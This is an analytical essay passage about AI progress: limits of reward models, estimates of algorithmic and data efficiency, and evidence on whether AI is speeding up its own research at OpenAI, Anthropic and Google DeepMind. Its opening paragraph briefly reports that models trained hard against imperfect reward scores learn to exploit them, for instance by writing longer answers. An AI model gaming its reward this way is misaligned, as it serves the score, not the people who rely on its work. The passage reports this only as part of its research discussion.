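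Developers can use reward models where checkers don't exist, but reward models also have limits. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a paper on training models to write, argues that ratings from non-experts can't certify expert quality. A model trained hard against an imperfect score also learns to exploit it, for instance by writing longer answers because raters tend to prefer them. In the paper's experiments, reinforcement learning distorted features such as sentence length and semicolon use. Adding simple programmed checks brought these features closer to human habits but didn't change the quality scores given by a language model, and nobody has a programmed check for whether an argument is good.

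The other approach is to make more work checkable. Epoch AI observes that since o3 much of the effort in reinforcement learning has gone into new fields beyond mathematics and code. Each new field needs tasks and a way to mark them before extra computing power can help. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* predicts that large teams of agents will become very good at anything even moderately checkable, such as software or financial analysis, but may still lag at writing, negotiation and product design.

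A convincing test of whether reinforcement learning on mathematics and code improves abilities in other fields would start with one large pretrained model that has been taught to follow instructions. Researchers would train copies of it with reinforcement learning on mathematics and code alone, giving each copy ten times as much compute as the one before. Experts who didn't know which copy they were reading would judge work in fields such as law, teaching and negotiation, with every copy using the same number of reasoning tokens. The tasks should include some that the original model fails in all of 100 attempts. If training on tasks with checkable answers widens abilities in general, the copies would begin to succeed at some of these, and at more of them with each tenfold increase in compute. If their scores rose at first and then levelled off, as conversation scores did in the small models,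 each additional field would need its own reward.

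## How much of the gain comes from hardware, data and programming

Reinforcement learning and long reasoning are advances in programming, but each also gave laboratories a new use for computing power, so it is hard to say how much of what networks can now do is due to hardware. The question doesn't arise in the old argument, where faster hardware and better programming are a single force. The distinction matters if either one slows down. If better methods work equally well on any machine, programming could keep widening what networks can do even if computing power stopped growing. If they help only on ever larger machines, a slowdown in hardware would slow progress in programming too.

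### How researchers measure compute efficiency

Researchers measure compute efficiency by picking an old result and finding how much less computation a newer method needs to match it. Suppose a method from 2020 needed 10^22 FLOP to reach a loss of 2.5, and a method from 2023 needs 10^21. Compute efficiency has then risen tenfold in three years, or about 2.2-fold a year.

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how far improved methods had reduced the compute needed for image recognition. They found that by 2019, matching AlexNet's performance took 44 times less compute than AlexNet had used in 2012. Because gains from methods multiply gains from hardware, they argued that a good model of AI progress should include both. They also proposed that an improvement of only a factor of two every five years would be a sign that progress in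 methods had slowed.

This way of measuring is poorly suited to judging breadth because it needs an old result to compare with. It can show that a familiar task now takes less computing power, but it can't measure the gain from doing a task that earlier methods could not do with any amount of it.

Language models are harder to compare, because researchers rarely repeat old training runs with new methods. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, relied mostly on results that other people had published. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 for which they knew the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the loss on one of three standard collections of text. They then fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which every parameter and every token counts for more as methods improve:

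L = A / (N × g^t)^α + B / (D × h^t)^β

Here t is the number of years since a starting date, and g and h are the factors by which methods improve each year in their use of parameters and text, respectively. A network with N parameters performs like one from the starting date with N × g^t parameters. Training compute is proportional to N × D, where D is the amount of training text, so compute efficiency grows by a factor of g × h a year.

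The fit implied that the compute needed for a given loss had halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That rate compounds to a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. Training compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, so it accounts for nearly 60% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. When Ho and colleagues instead estimated how much each factor had lowered the predicted loss, they attributed 60 to 95% of the reduction to larger models and data sets and the rest to better methods.

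The researchers acknowledge that nobody has directly observed a 22,000-fold gain. Better methods and larger training runs arrived at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate by fitting a formula. The formula also assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given date. Epoch AI reports a calculation by Parker Whitfill that correcting for this could reduce the estimated rate of progress by up to a factor of nine. The fit cannot show whether gains came from better text or from better use of the same text.

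### How much the estimates differ

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, estimate that efficiency improves about threefold a year, but could not rule out anything from 2-fold to 6-fold. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3-fold to 60-fold. Epoch AI's best guess, which covers later training as well as pretraining, is 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold.

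Estimates vary partly because companies rarely publish training compute, so many rest on a handful of models. The simplest method is to compare models with similar scores to see how quickly the compute used to train them falls. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 did about as well with a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone would give an implausible gain of about 240 million-fold a year.

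Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the output of a larger one, also distorts the figures. DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of an earlier language model, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. But BERT had to be trained first, and the usual count excludes that compute.

Programming's share of the gain depends largely on which estimate is used. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year and spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold. The table combines these figures with different estimates of the gain from methods and data. The shares are on a logarithmic scale because the three factors multiply.

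| Yearly gain from methods and data | Share due to cheaper computing | Share due to higher spending | Share due to methods and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 20% | 45% | 34% |
| 3-fold | 17% | 38% | 45% |
| 6-fold | 13% | 29% | 58% |
| 10-fold | 11% | 25% | 64% |

Cheaper computing contributes least in every row, although older versions of the argument relied on it most. Hardware has grown mainly because companies have bought more of it.

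### Methods that pay off only at scale

Most of these estimates assume that a better method saves the same share of compute in a small run as in a large one. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates how the saving could instead grow with scale. In its invented example, the mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only a few parts of the network, reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in runs of 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 in runs of 10^25 FLOP.

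A slight difference between two scaling curves can produce this. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute leaves 71% of the reducible loss with the old method and 68% with the new one. If the new method reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP, it will reduce it by a factor of 4 at 10^25. Below about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, the new method is worse than the old one, so a researcher who tried it only on a small machine would probably discard it.

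The table compares this example with a real change, from the 2020 advice on dividing a training budget to the Chinchilla advice. The figures for the real change come from a formula that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) derives from the published Chinchilla fit.

| Compute used by the old method (FLOP) | Saving from the invented method | Saving from the Chinchilla advice |
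|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.1-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 10^22 | 1.8-fold | 3.4-fold |
| 10^24 | 3.1-fold | 18-fold |
| 10^25 | 4-fold | 46-fold |

With 10^25 FLOP, a laboratory following the 2020 advice would build a network of about 6 trillion parameters and train it on only 260 billion tokens. No laboratory did this, so these figures are only calculations. Ho and colleagues estimated a saving of only 2 to 4 times for the largest models of their time.

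To find out how common such methods are, Gundlach and colleagues varied one component of a small modern transformer at a time, such as the procedure that adjusts the parameters or the way the network represents the order of tokens. They measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2.

The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains made since the LSTM, an older design that reads a passage one token at a time, gives a 21.7-fold improvement, but all the changes together gave only 7.9-fold. The researchers had not tested mixture-of-experts designs, better data or better tokenizers. Adding estimates for these from other studies brought the total to about 76-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

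Most of the missing gain appeared when they trained both designs at a range of sizes, because the transformer's advantage grew from 8-fold at a reducible loss of 3.4 to 29-fold at 2.5. A transformer with older components improved with scale almost as fast as a modern one, so the refinements since 2017 had hardly changed the slope. Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023, gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold:

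- The switch from the LSTM to the transformer contributes a factor of 352.
- The Chinchilla advice contributes a factor of 3.7.
- Everything else contributes a factor of 2.6.

The transformer and the Chinchilla advice account for 88% of the total gain from better methods on a logarithmic scale, and both help more in larger training runs. For a developer limited to 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would bring in ten years. Better methods have therefore helped large companies much more than small ones.

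These figures come from extrapolating far beyond the scale of the experiments. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips, and Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP. A 25% change in the difference between the two slopes can move the total to as little as 485 or as much as about 36,000. Researchers have also put far less effort into tuning LSTMs than transformers, so better settings might narrow the gap.

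Other evidence suggests that scale matters even more than Gundlach and colleagues found. They treat the mixture-of-experts design as a constant twofold saving. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one study that found a 7-fold saving at 10^22 FLOP and another that found a 20-fold saving at 10^20. These estimates differ widely, but in both studies the saving grew with compute.

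If the value of a method depends on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts models, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency rises by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. A company could therefore report exponential progress in its methods for years by using more compute, without inventing anything new.

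### Better data or better models

"Programming" in the old argument covers both the design of a network and the choice of its training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the two by experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one openly published recipe for building and training a model and one public text dataset. They then trained models using combinations of these recipes and datasets, with up to 10^19 FLOP.

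The oldest recipe was GPT-2's, and the oldest collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The newest collections draw on the whole web and use a trained classifier to predict which pages will improve a model. Patel and Han compared models by their average score on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions, because loss on a fixed text would not have been a fair comparison between models trained on different collections.

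At 10^19 FLOP, the newest data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and the newest recipe by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were largely independent, since a model that simply added the effects of data and recipe explained 88% of the variation in scores. Together they reduced the compute needed about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, with data supplying about two thirds of the gain on a logarithmic scale. This is slower than the usual estimate of threefold a year, as one would expect if small runs benefit less from new methods, though this rate is based on test scores and the usual estimate on loss.

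Patel and Han give two reasons why large models may differ from small ones. The first is that, in their view, improvements in design have mattered more for making large amounts of compute usable than for saving compute. As networks and clusters of chips grow, the corrections to the parameters can become far too large or shrink to almost nothing, memory can run out, and training can become impractically slow. Much research on models has gone into removing these obstacles, which never arise in experiments with small networks.

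The second reason is that small networks have little capacity, so filling it with poor text does a lot of harm, while a large network can learn from nearly everything without much harm. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to go through the same pages dozens of times, which works worse than training on a larger collection of lower average quality. This problem is worse because companies train leading models for up to 100 times longer than the Chinchilla ratio implies, to make each answer cheaper.

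Both reasons suggest the balance shifts towards model design as scale increases. A study that Forethought cites found that filtering data helps less as compute grows, and that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison of data sets in runs of 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP. Most older web collections were within a factor of 3 of one another, but the newest was reportedly ten times better. GPT-4 used about two million times as much compute as the largest runs in Patel and Han's experiment, so the experiment's ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 may not hold for leading models.

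Data also appears to matter at the largest scale. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it, including on tasks for reinforcement learning. It also notes that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by methods that need larger runs. Neither observation measures how much of the gain comes from data. Patel and Han also did not test synthetic data, which further gains may depend on if new text runs short.

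### Whether programming can carry progress alone

If the gains from programming depend on large amounts of compute, a hardware slowdown would also slow progress in programming. Forethought estimated this effect from an earlier version of the LSTM experiments, which gave larger totals than the later one. With the actual growth in compute, it estimated that efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. If compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and almost all of that gain would have come from the transformer.

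Progress in methods would thus have been about half as fast without more hardware, and much slower still without one exceptional invention. In a hardware freeze, laboratories would keep the gains already made, because they would still have their present machines and methods, but they would lose the further gains from using known methods in larger runs.

Davidson accepts this reasoning but thinks it changes little. The question is whether progress could sustain itself on fixed hardware if AI systems did the programming. Davidson guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, so training compute has little time to grow between measurements. In another hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so the company records a 3.3-fold gain.

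To find the gain on fixed hardware, the company should instead use its 2026 methods to train a model with 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the result, the gain is 2.5-fold. The correction is modest because compute only tripled between the two models. It would be much larger if the company compared its current methods with those from before a thousandfold increase in compute.

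The arithmetic holds even for the switch from the LSTM to the transformer. Given the slopes Gundlach and colleagues measured, tripling the compute increases the transformer's advantage by only a third to a half, depending on which design's compute is tripled. But outsiders don't know how companies measure their progress, and Davidson asks the companies to publish the data. The argument also doesn't apply to public estimates such as the eight-month halving, because Ho and colleagues fitted theirs to more than a decade of growing compute.

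Davidson's correction concerns methods already discovered. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues that finding new methods also takes large amounts of compute. On a small version of GPT-2, Josephson's team combined three improvements that help at any size and got a 3.5-fold gain, whereas the transformer gives a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale. Multi-query attention, a way to save memory, showed little benefit in 2019 tests on small models but became important as models grew. Josephson concludes that "hardware and algorithms are complements".

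Small experiments can also make an idea look better than it is. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A laboratory without the compute for large tests would find it hard to tell these ideas from useful ones.

Davidson had earlier objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress in methods had not slowed despite fewer runs at the largest scale. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, far more than independent researchers can get. This is good evidence that experiments need a lot of compute, but weaker evidence that they need a growing amount, which is what would matter in a slowdown. A company whose stock of chips stopped growing could still run thousands of such experiments.

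Progress on fixed hardware depends on how many good methods remain to be found at that scale. Forethought describes successive pools of methods, each of which opens only when training runs are large enough for its methods to show a clear advantage. On fixed hardware, researchers would eventually exhaust the pools already open. Nobody knows how soon, and past progress may be a poor guide, since a pool that opens at 10^27 FLOP could hold many more or far fewer good methods than earlier ones.

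The Chinese company DeepSeek provides a partial test because export controls limited its access to the best chips. Its final training run for DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on more powerful chips for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. Josephson credits better methods, including a mixture-of-experts design. Programming can evidently replace a great deal of hardware when the goal is to match what an existing network can do. But the methods that helped DeepSeek most also work best in large runs, so the case does not show that programming alone could extend what the best networks can do.

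Better data looks like a more promising way to progress without more hardware, because Patel and Han's experiment achieved its 12-fold gain with a fixed amount of compute. Better data would help the largest models less if the quantity of their data matters more than how carefully it is selected.

The remaining uncertainty is large. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes experts' disagreement to flawed data and models. GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Karthik Tadepalli, October 2026) simulated AI progress with fixed compute and human labour. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations. The rate at which compute efficiency improves accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in whether it did, more than any other factor.

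## Whether AI is now speeding up its own development

Progress on fixed hardware could sustain itself only if AI systems took over much of the research, and in 2026 several groups tried to measure whether this had begun. If it has, progress will be faster than the trends from earlier years, when people did nearly all the research, and the range of things neural networks can do could widen faster than the growth in computing power suggests.

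The evidence comes from three companies, and it conflicts. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in early 2026. Starting in late 2025, Anthropic's models gained points on a capability index about twice as fast as before. Google DeepMind looked for a speed-up in its own work and found nothing significant.

### When a speed-up sustains itself

AI can make research faster without setting off a chain reaction. Suppose a laboratory keeps doubling its compute efficiency. After each doubling it has better AI help, which makes its research *s* times as fast. But the easy ideas run out, so each doubling also takes *d* times as much research as the one before. The time per doubling then changes by a factor of d/s at every step. In this invented example, the first doubling takes six months:

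| Gain in research speed (s) | Growth in difficulty (d) | Months taken by the first five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 6, 4.8, 3.8, 3.1, 2.5 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 6, 6.5, 7.1, 7.8, 8.5 |

In the first row, progress keeps accelerating until something else, such as a shortage of chips, stops it. In the last row, progress slows down even though AI helps at every step. A company can therefore be right that AI makes its researchers faster, even if it is nowhere near runaway progress. Real laboratories also hire people and buy chips, which can hide either pattern for years.

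### The bend in OpenAI's loss

On 24 November 2026, two days after Pachocki published OpenAI's losses, Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham analysed them for METR. They fitted two straight lines that meet at a bend, using a program to find the bend date and slopes that together gave the smallest errors. The best fit put the bend in February 2026. Before it, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and after it by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model with an even lower loss, so the exclusion did not create the bend.

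The multiple of seven is uncertain because it comes from a handful of models and divides by a very small number. METR now gives a range of four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. The first trend line also averages a clear fall between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with the nearly flat years that followed, so the new pace looks fast partly because OpenAI's pretraining had barely been improving.

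A bend in a graph over time doesn't show what caused it. OpenAI could have trained with far more compute, found better methods, or done both. Cotra and Denain note that more data would help interpret the change. The graph Raschka asked for, with training FLOP in place of dates, would be a good start. If the recent models lie on the same curve as the older ones, the improvement came from more compute alone. If they lie below it, compute efficiency rose.

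### A backlog, or a flaw in the sample

A less dramatic explanation is that OpenAI released two years of delayed work at once. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a page of comments on the forum LessWrong, argues that this should be the default explanation. OpenAI had by most accounts failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw estimates that five to six months separated Spud from the network behind GPT-6.2. That is long enough for another large training run, since outsiders usually estimate that the biggest ones take three to four months. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems with pretraining, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then quickly used up computing power for which it had previously lacked a working method.

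The loss figures fit this account well. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, has about the same loss as GPT-4.5, from early 2025, so the first part of the steep fall only brought OpenAI back to a level it had reached before. Together, METR's two lines give an average fall of about 0.05 a year since the start of 2023. If gw is right, that average is closer to the underlying pace than the slope of either line, and the loss should soon start to fall more slowly.

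Anthropic's smaller acceleration gives some further support to the view that much of OpenAI's was a recovery from a long stall. METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, and suggests that this is partly because it had kept falling before then while OpenAI's was nearly flat. But a backlog at OpenAI can't explain why Anthropic's loss would fall faster too. AI may also have helped to clear the backlog, so the two explanations are compatible.

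If the bend is an artefact of measurement, as Toby Ord worries, none of these explanations is needed. Raschka expects some future gains in pretraining to come from dull work "like figuring out how much code to put in the training mix". Such work could lower the loss on OpenAI's sample of code much more than on other text. This could easily have exaggerated the bend, but it probably doesn't account for all of it, since Anthropic measured its models on a different sample and still saw some acceleration.

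### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The closest outside look at the question is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

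Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. The public can see only part of the evidence, a set of scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR also had scores for unreleased models. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), these models were placed on the same timeline using the day most employees could first use them.

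Globaia, a website that charts the growth of AI, puts the slope at about 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 since. The ratio is 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The ratio also depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. With other assumptions, most of which fit the data about equally well, METR got ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

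The ratio falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, and METR offers two possible explanations. If Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025, part of its later rise was catching up, and 1.4 is closer to the true ratio for the field. If the rivals' earlier models were tuned more closely to the benchmarks, their old scores were too high, and 1.4 is too low.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This matters for the old argument because it leaves better methods and data as the likely source, whether people or AI found them. METR guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, and that other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, so AI alone would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast.

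The 80% figure is much less certain than the 1.9 figure. METR calls it substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another favoured an explanation that METR's report shows only as "[redacted non-AI factor]".

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of progress in methods. Anthropic's reason was that the details could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. One METR team member had a conflict of interest, having received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, but a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

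Anthropic's own estimates had been moving in the same direction. In August it said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version of the document put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

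### A jump or a steeper slope

Instead of following two joined lines, Anthropic's scores might have jumped once, when the company introduced its larger Mythos models, and then kept rising at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that this reading is defensible from the public models alone, but argues that the unreleased models rule it out because their scores keep climbing along the steeper line. Adding the newest of them raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in the document that Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model.

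There could have been both a jump and a steeper slope. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph in several ways. With a jump at the first Mythos model, the slope afterwards is 1.63 times the earlier one. If the new slope starts ten weeks later, to allow for the delay before a better model can influence the next, the factor is 1.69. dprkay guesses that Anthropic was progressing about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently. The graph has too few models and too wide margins of error to confirm that guess or rule it out.

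If Anthropic's pace doubled once and stays there, 2027 will bring about two years of progress at the old rate. If each gain speeds up the next, 2027 will bring four to five years of progress, according to a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Globaia cites three writers at the publication Scheme, who point out that METR's data fit both possibilities about equally well.

### One speed-up per laboratory

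*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, another page of comments on LessWrong, contains an explanation that doesn't involve AI speeding up its own development. In 2024, when reasoning models arrived, the best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast. Looking at each company separately, the blogger nostalgebraist finds that OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024, and that Anthropic's did so in late 2025, by about the same amount. The field as a whole never doubled its pace a second time, which would have made it four times as fast. On this account, each company doubled its pace once, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning, and Anthropic began later than OpenAI.

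This is a strong objection to treating Anthropic's bend as proof that AI is speeding up its own development, since nobody credited coding agents with the bend of 2024. It also fits METR's view that causes other than AI mattered in late 2025. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already reason at length before answering in early 2025, so the explanation works only if Anthropic didn't scale up that training until months later. METR saw the company's data on reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the current speed-up to AI, but outsiders can't see what persuaded it.

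Reinforcement learning also doesn't explain the bend in OpenAI's loss, because it leaves loss almost unchanged. The bends at the two companies would then need separate causes, such as late reinforcement learning at Anthropic and a backlog at OpenAI. AI assistance could explain both, which counts in its favour, but companies quite often have good years for unrelated reasons.

### Faster researchers and faster progress

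In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated the most capable internal model's effect on their own work at a factor of about 12, which METR treated as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for a training run, and ten quick experiments can all fail. One researcher described a more believable gain, which is that people now try far more of the experiments they used to skip because each idea took a day or two to program.

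Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued that under standard economic assumptions, this meant coding agents alone were making individual researchers more than twice as productive. Some METR colleagues disagreed.

The answer depends on how far code can replace thought. Suppose, as a simplification, that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and thinking the other half. If every result needs code and thought in fixed proportion, then even if coding took no time, the number of results would at most double. The amount of useful code would also at most double, so most of an eightfold increase in code would be wasted. But if more code can partly replace thought, for instance by testing ideas that people once had to judge in their heads, output might grow as the geometric mean of the two.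 Eight times the code with the same amount of thought would then produce √8, or about 2.8, times the output. One reader replied to Kwa that in product development people now test ideas faster but find good ones about as often as before.

Anthropic has also measured how much of the work of making its models Claude does. It divided that work into 378 kinds of task and had Claude rate its own share of each one every month. According to Globaia, the share of the work in which Claude took a general request, did most of the work and left a person to approve the result grew from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. AI collaborated or led in more than 90% of the work, and no part of it was fully automated. Claude's ratings matched staff ratings exactly 59% of the time, compared with 35% for two staff members rating the same task.

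METR likewise found that AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life". People still seem to be better at choosing what to try next. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) gives METR's update on what public models can do. METR's tests now include much longer and more open-ended tasks than it used for its earlier graph of time horizons. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

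If research needs judgement as well as code, weak judgement limits how much AI can speed up its own development, though the limit may be looser in some parts of the work than in others. Patel and Han report a remark by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that many past improvements in training data look like things an automated researcher could find by trial and error, training small models on different datasets and keeping whichever dataset worked best. Better data supplied most of the gain in Patel and Han's small experiments, so AI could speed up a large part of pretraining research without much judgement about which ideas are promising.

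### Why the capability indices did not bend

If AI had greatly accelerated OpenAI's progress in February 2026, scores on general tests should have started rising faster at about the same time. They did not on either the Epoch Capabilities Index or METR's own index, MCI. On 5 December, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation in a METR research note, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ in how well they predict the next token and in how effectively they use many tokens of output to work something out. Models can write as much as they need on both indices, so progress in either ability raises their scores, while the loss reflects only the first.

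Suppose, with invented numbers, that better use of output tokens added 13 points to OpenAI's best score on the index in 2025, and better prediction added 1. In 2026, better use of tokens adds 6 points and better prediction adds 8. If the points from better prediction are proportional to the fall in loss, the loss falls eight times as fast in 2026. But the index rises by 14 points in both years, because the smaller gain from token use offsets the larger gain from prediction.

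This explains the mismatch only if one kind of progress slowed just as the other sped up. That could happen if OpenAI moved people and chips from reinforcement learning back to pretraining, though nobody outside the company can check. METR describes its notes as unpolished and less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. The indices may also have lagged behind the change. The best score on Epoch AI's index was 162 in June 2026 and, according to Globaia, 174 in November, after Claude Fable 5.2 came out. That is about 29 points a year, twice the pace since late 2024, but the estimate rests on only two scores, and Epoch AI refits the whole scale whenever it adds a model.

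### Google DeepMind and the sceptics

Google DeepMind's figures are evidence against a general acceleration in AI development. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and investment in the organisation.

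Within weeks, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, gave a different impression. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains, in an interview reported by The News International in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). The statements may be compatible, since AI can contribute a great deal to each new model while the pace of improvement stays the same. An index deserves more weight than a remark in an interview, but Google DeepMind, like Anthropic, produced its index itself, and the October finding came too early to cover the recent gains Kavukcuoglu described.

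In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam makes the fullest case that the loop is weak. He accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies, but he estimates that the feedback would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. Large gains in research output produce only small gains in the models, because ideas get harder to find and each further step takes exponentially more resources. Better AI may be needed just to keep up the present pace. This view corresponds to the bottom row of the earlier table, and it would explain how AI could write most of Google DeepMind's code while the company's index rose no faster.

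Naam published the essay in September 2026, before METR's study and OpenAI's loss figures, so its argument that acceleration is not visible needs revising. METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either, and Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The essay's argument about the strength of the feedback loop holds up better, because going twice as fast shows that AI helps, but not that each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Naam also concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that the field needs better data.

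METR saw no clear bottleneck in methods, compute or data over the following twelve months, which is evidence against Naam's view, at least for 2027. However, METR's view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study, and Anthropic redacted the details. Lorica reports that Pachocki expects a burst of breakthroughs in AI training algorithms, like the recent one in mathematics, perhaps as early as 2027 and with AI contributing to the discoveries. The analogy may be too hopeful, because many open problems in mathematics have answers that a program can check in minutes, while a new training method can be proven only in an expensive run.

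### Measurements that would separate the explanations

The explanations predict different things, and the companies already hold most of the data needed to compare them.

| Explanation | Loss on text other than code | Compute needed to reach a fixed loss | Pace in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is improving the methods, and the loop is strong | Falls faster too | Shrinks faster and faster | Keeps rising |
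| OpenAI cleared a backlog | Falls faster too | Drops once, then shrinks at the old rate | OpenAI's loss slows down again |
| OpenAI trained with much more compute | Falls faster too | Shrinks at the old rate | Follows spending |
| OpenAI's sample of code misleads | Falls at the old rate | Shrinks faster on code only | Depends on the training mix |
| Each laboratory sped up once through reinforcement learning | Hardly affected | Hardly affected | Index scores keep rising at today's rate |

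The middle column is the most useful. A company could retrain one modest model every few months with its latest methods and publish how much compute each one needed to reach the same loss on the same varied text. It should repeat this at two or three sizes, because some methods help only in large runs. Anthropic's redacted estimates of progress in methods presumably include something similar. Publishing them a year late would help competitors little and let outsiders check METR's main conclusion.

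Even a clear rise in compute efficiency would not show how much of it AI caused. To find out, a company could randomly assign research projects to use either its newest internal model or one from a year earlier. After some months, it would compare how much training compute each group's methods save. Repeating the experiment with each new generation of models would show whether the advantage grows faster than the work gets harder, which no benchmark trend can show. The experiment would slow down half of the projects, so a company in close competition has a reason not to run it.

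## Whether computing power can keep growing

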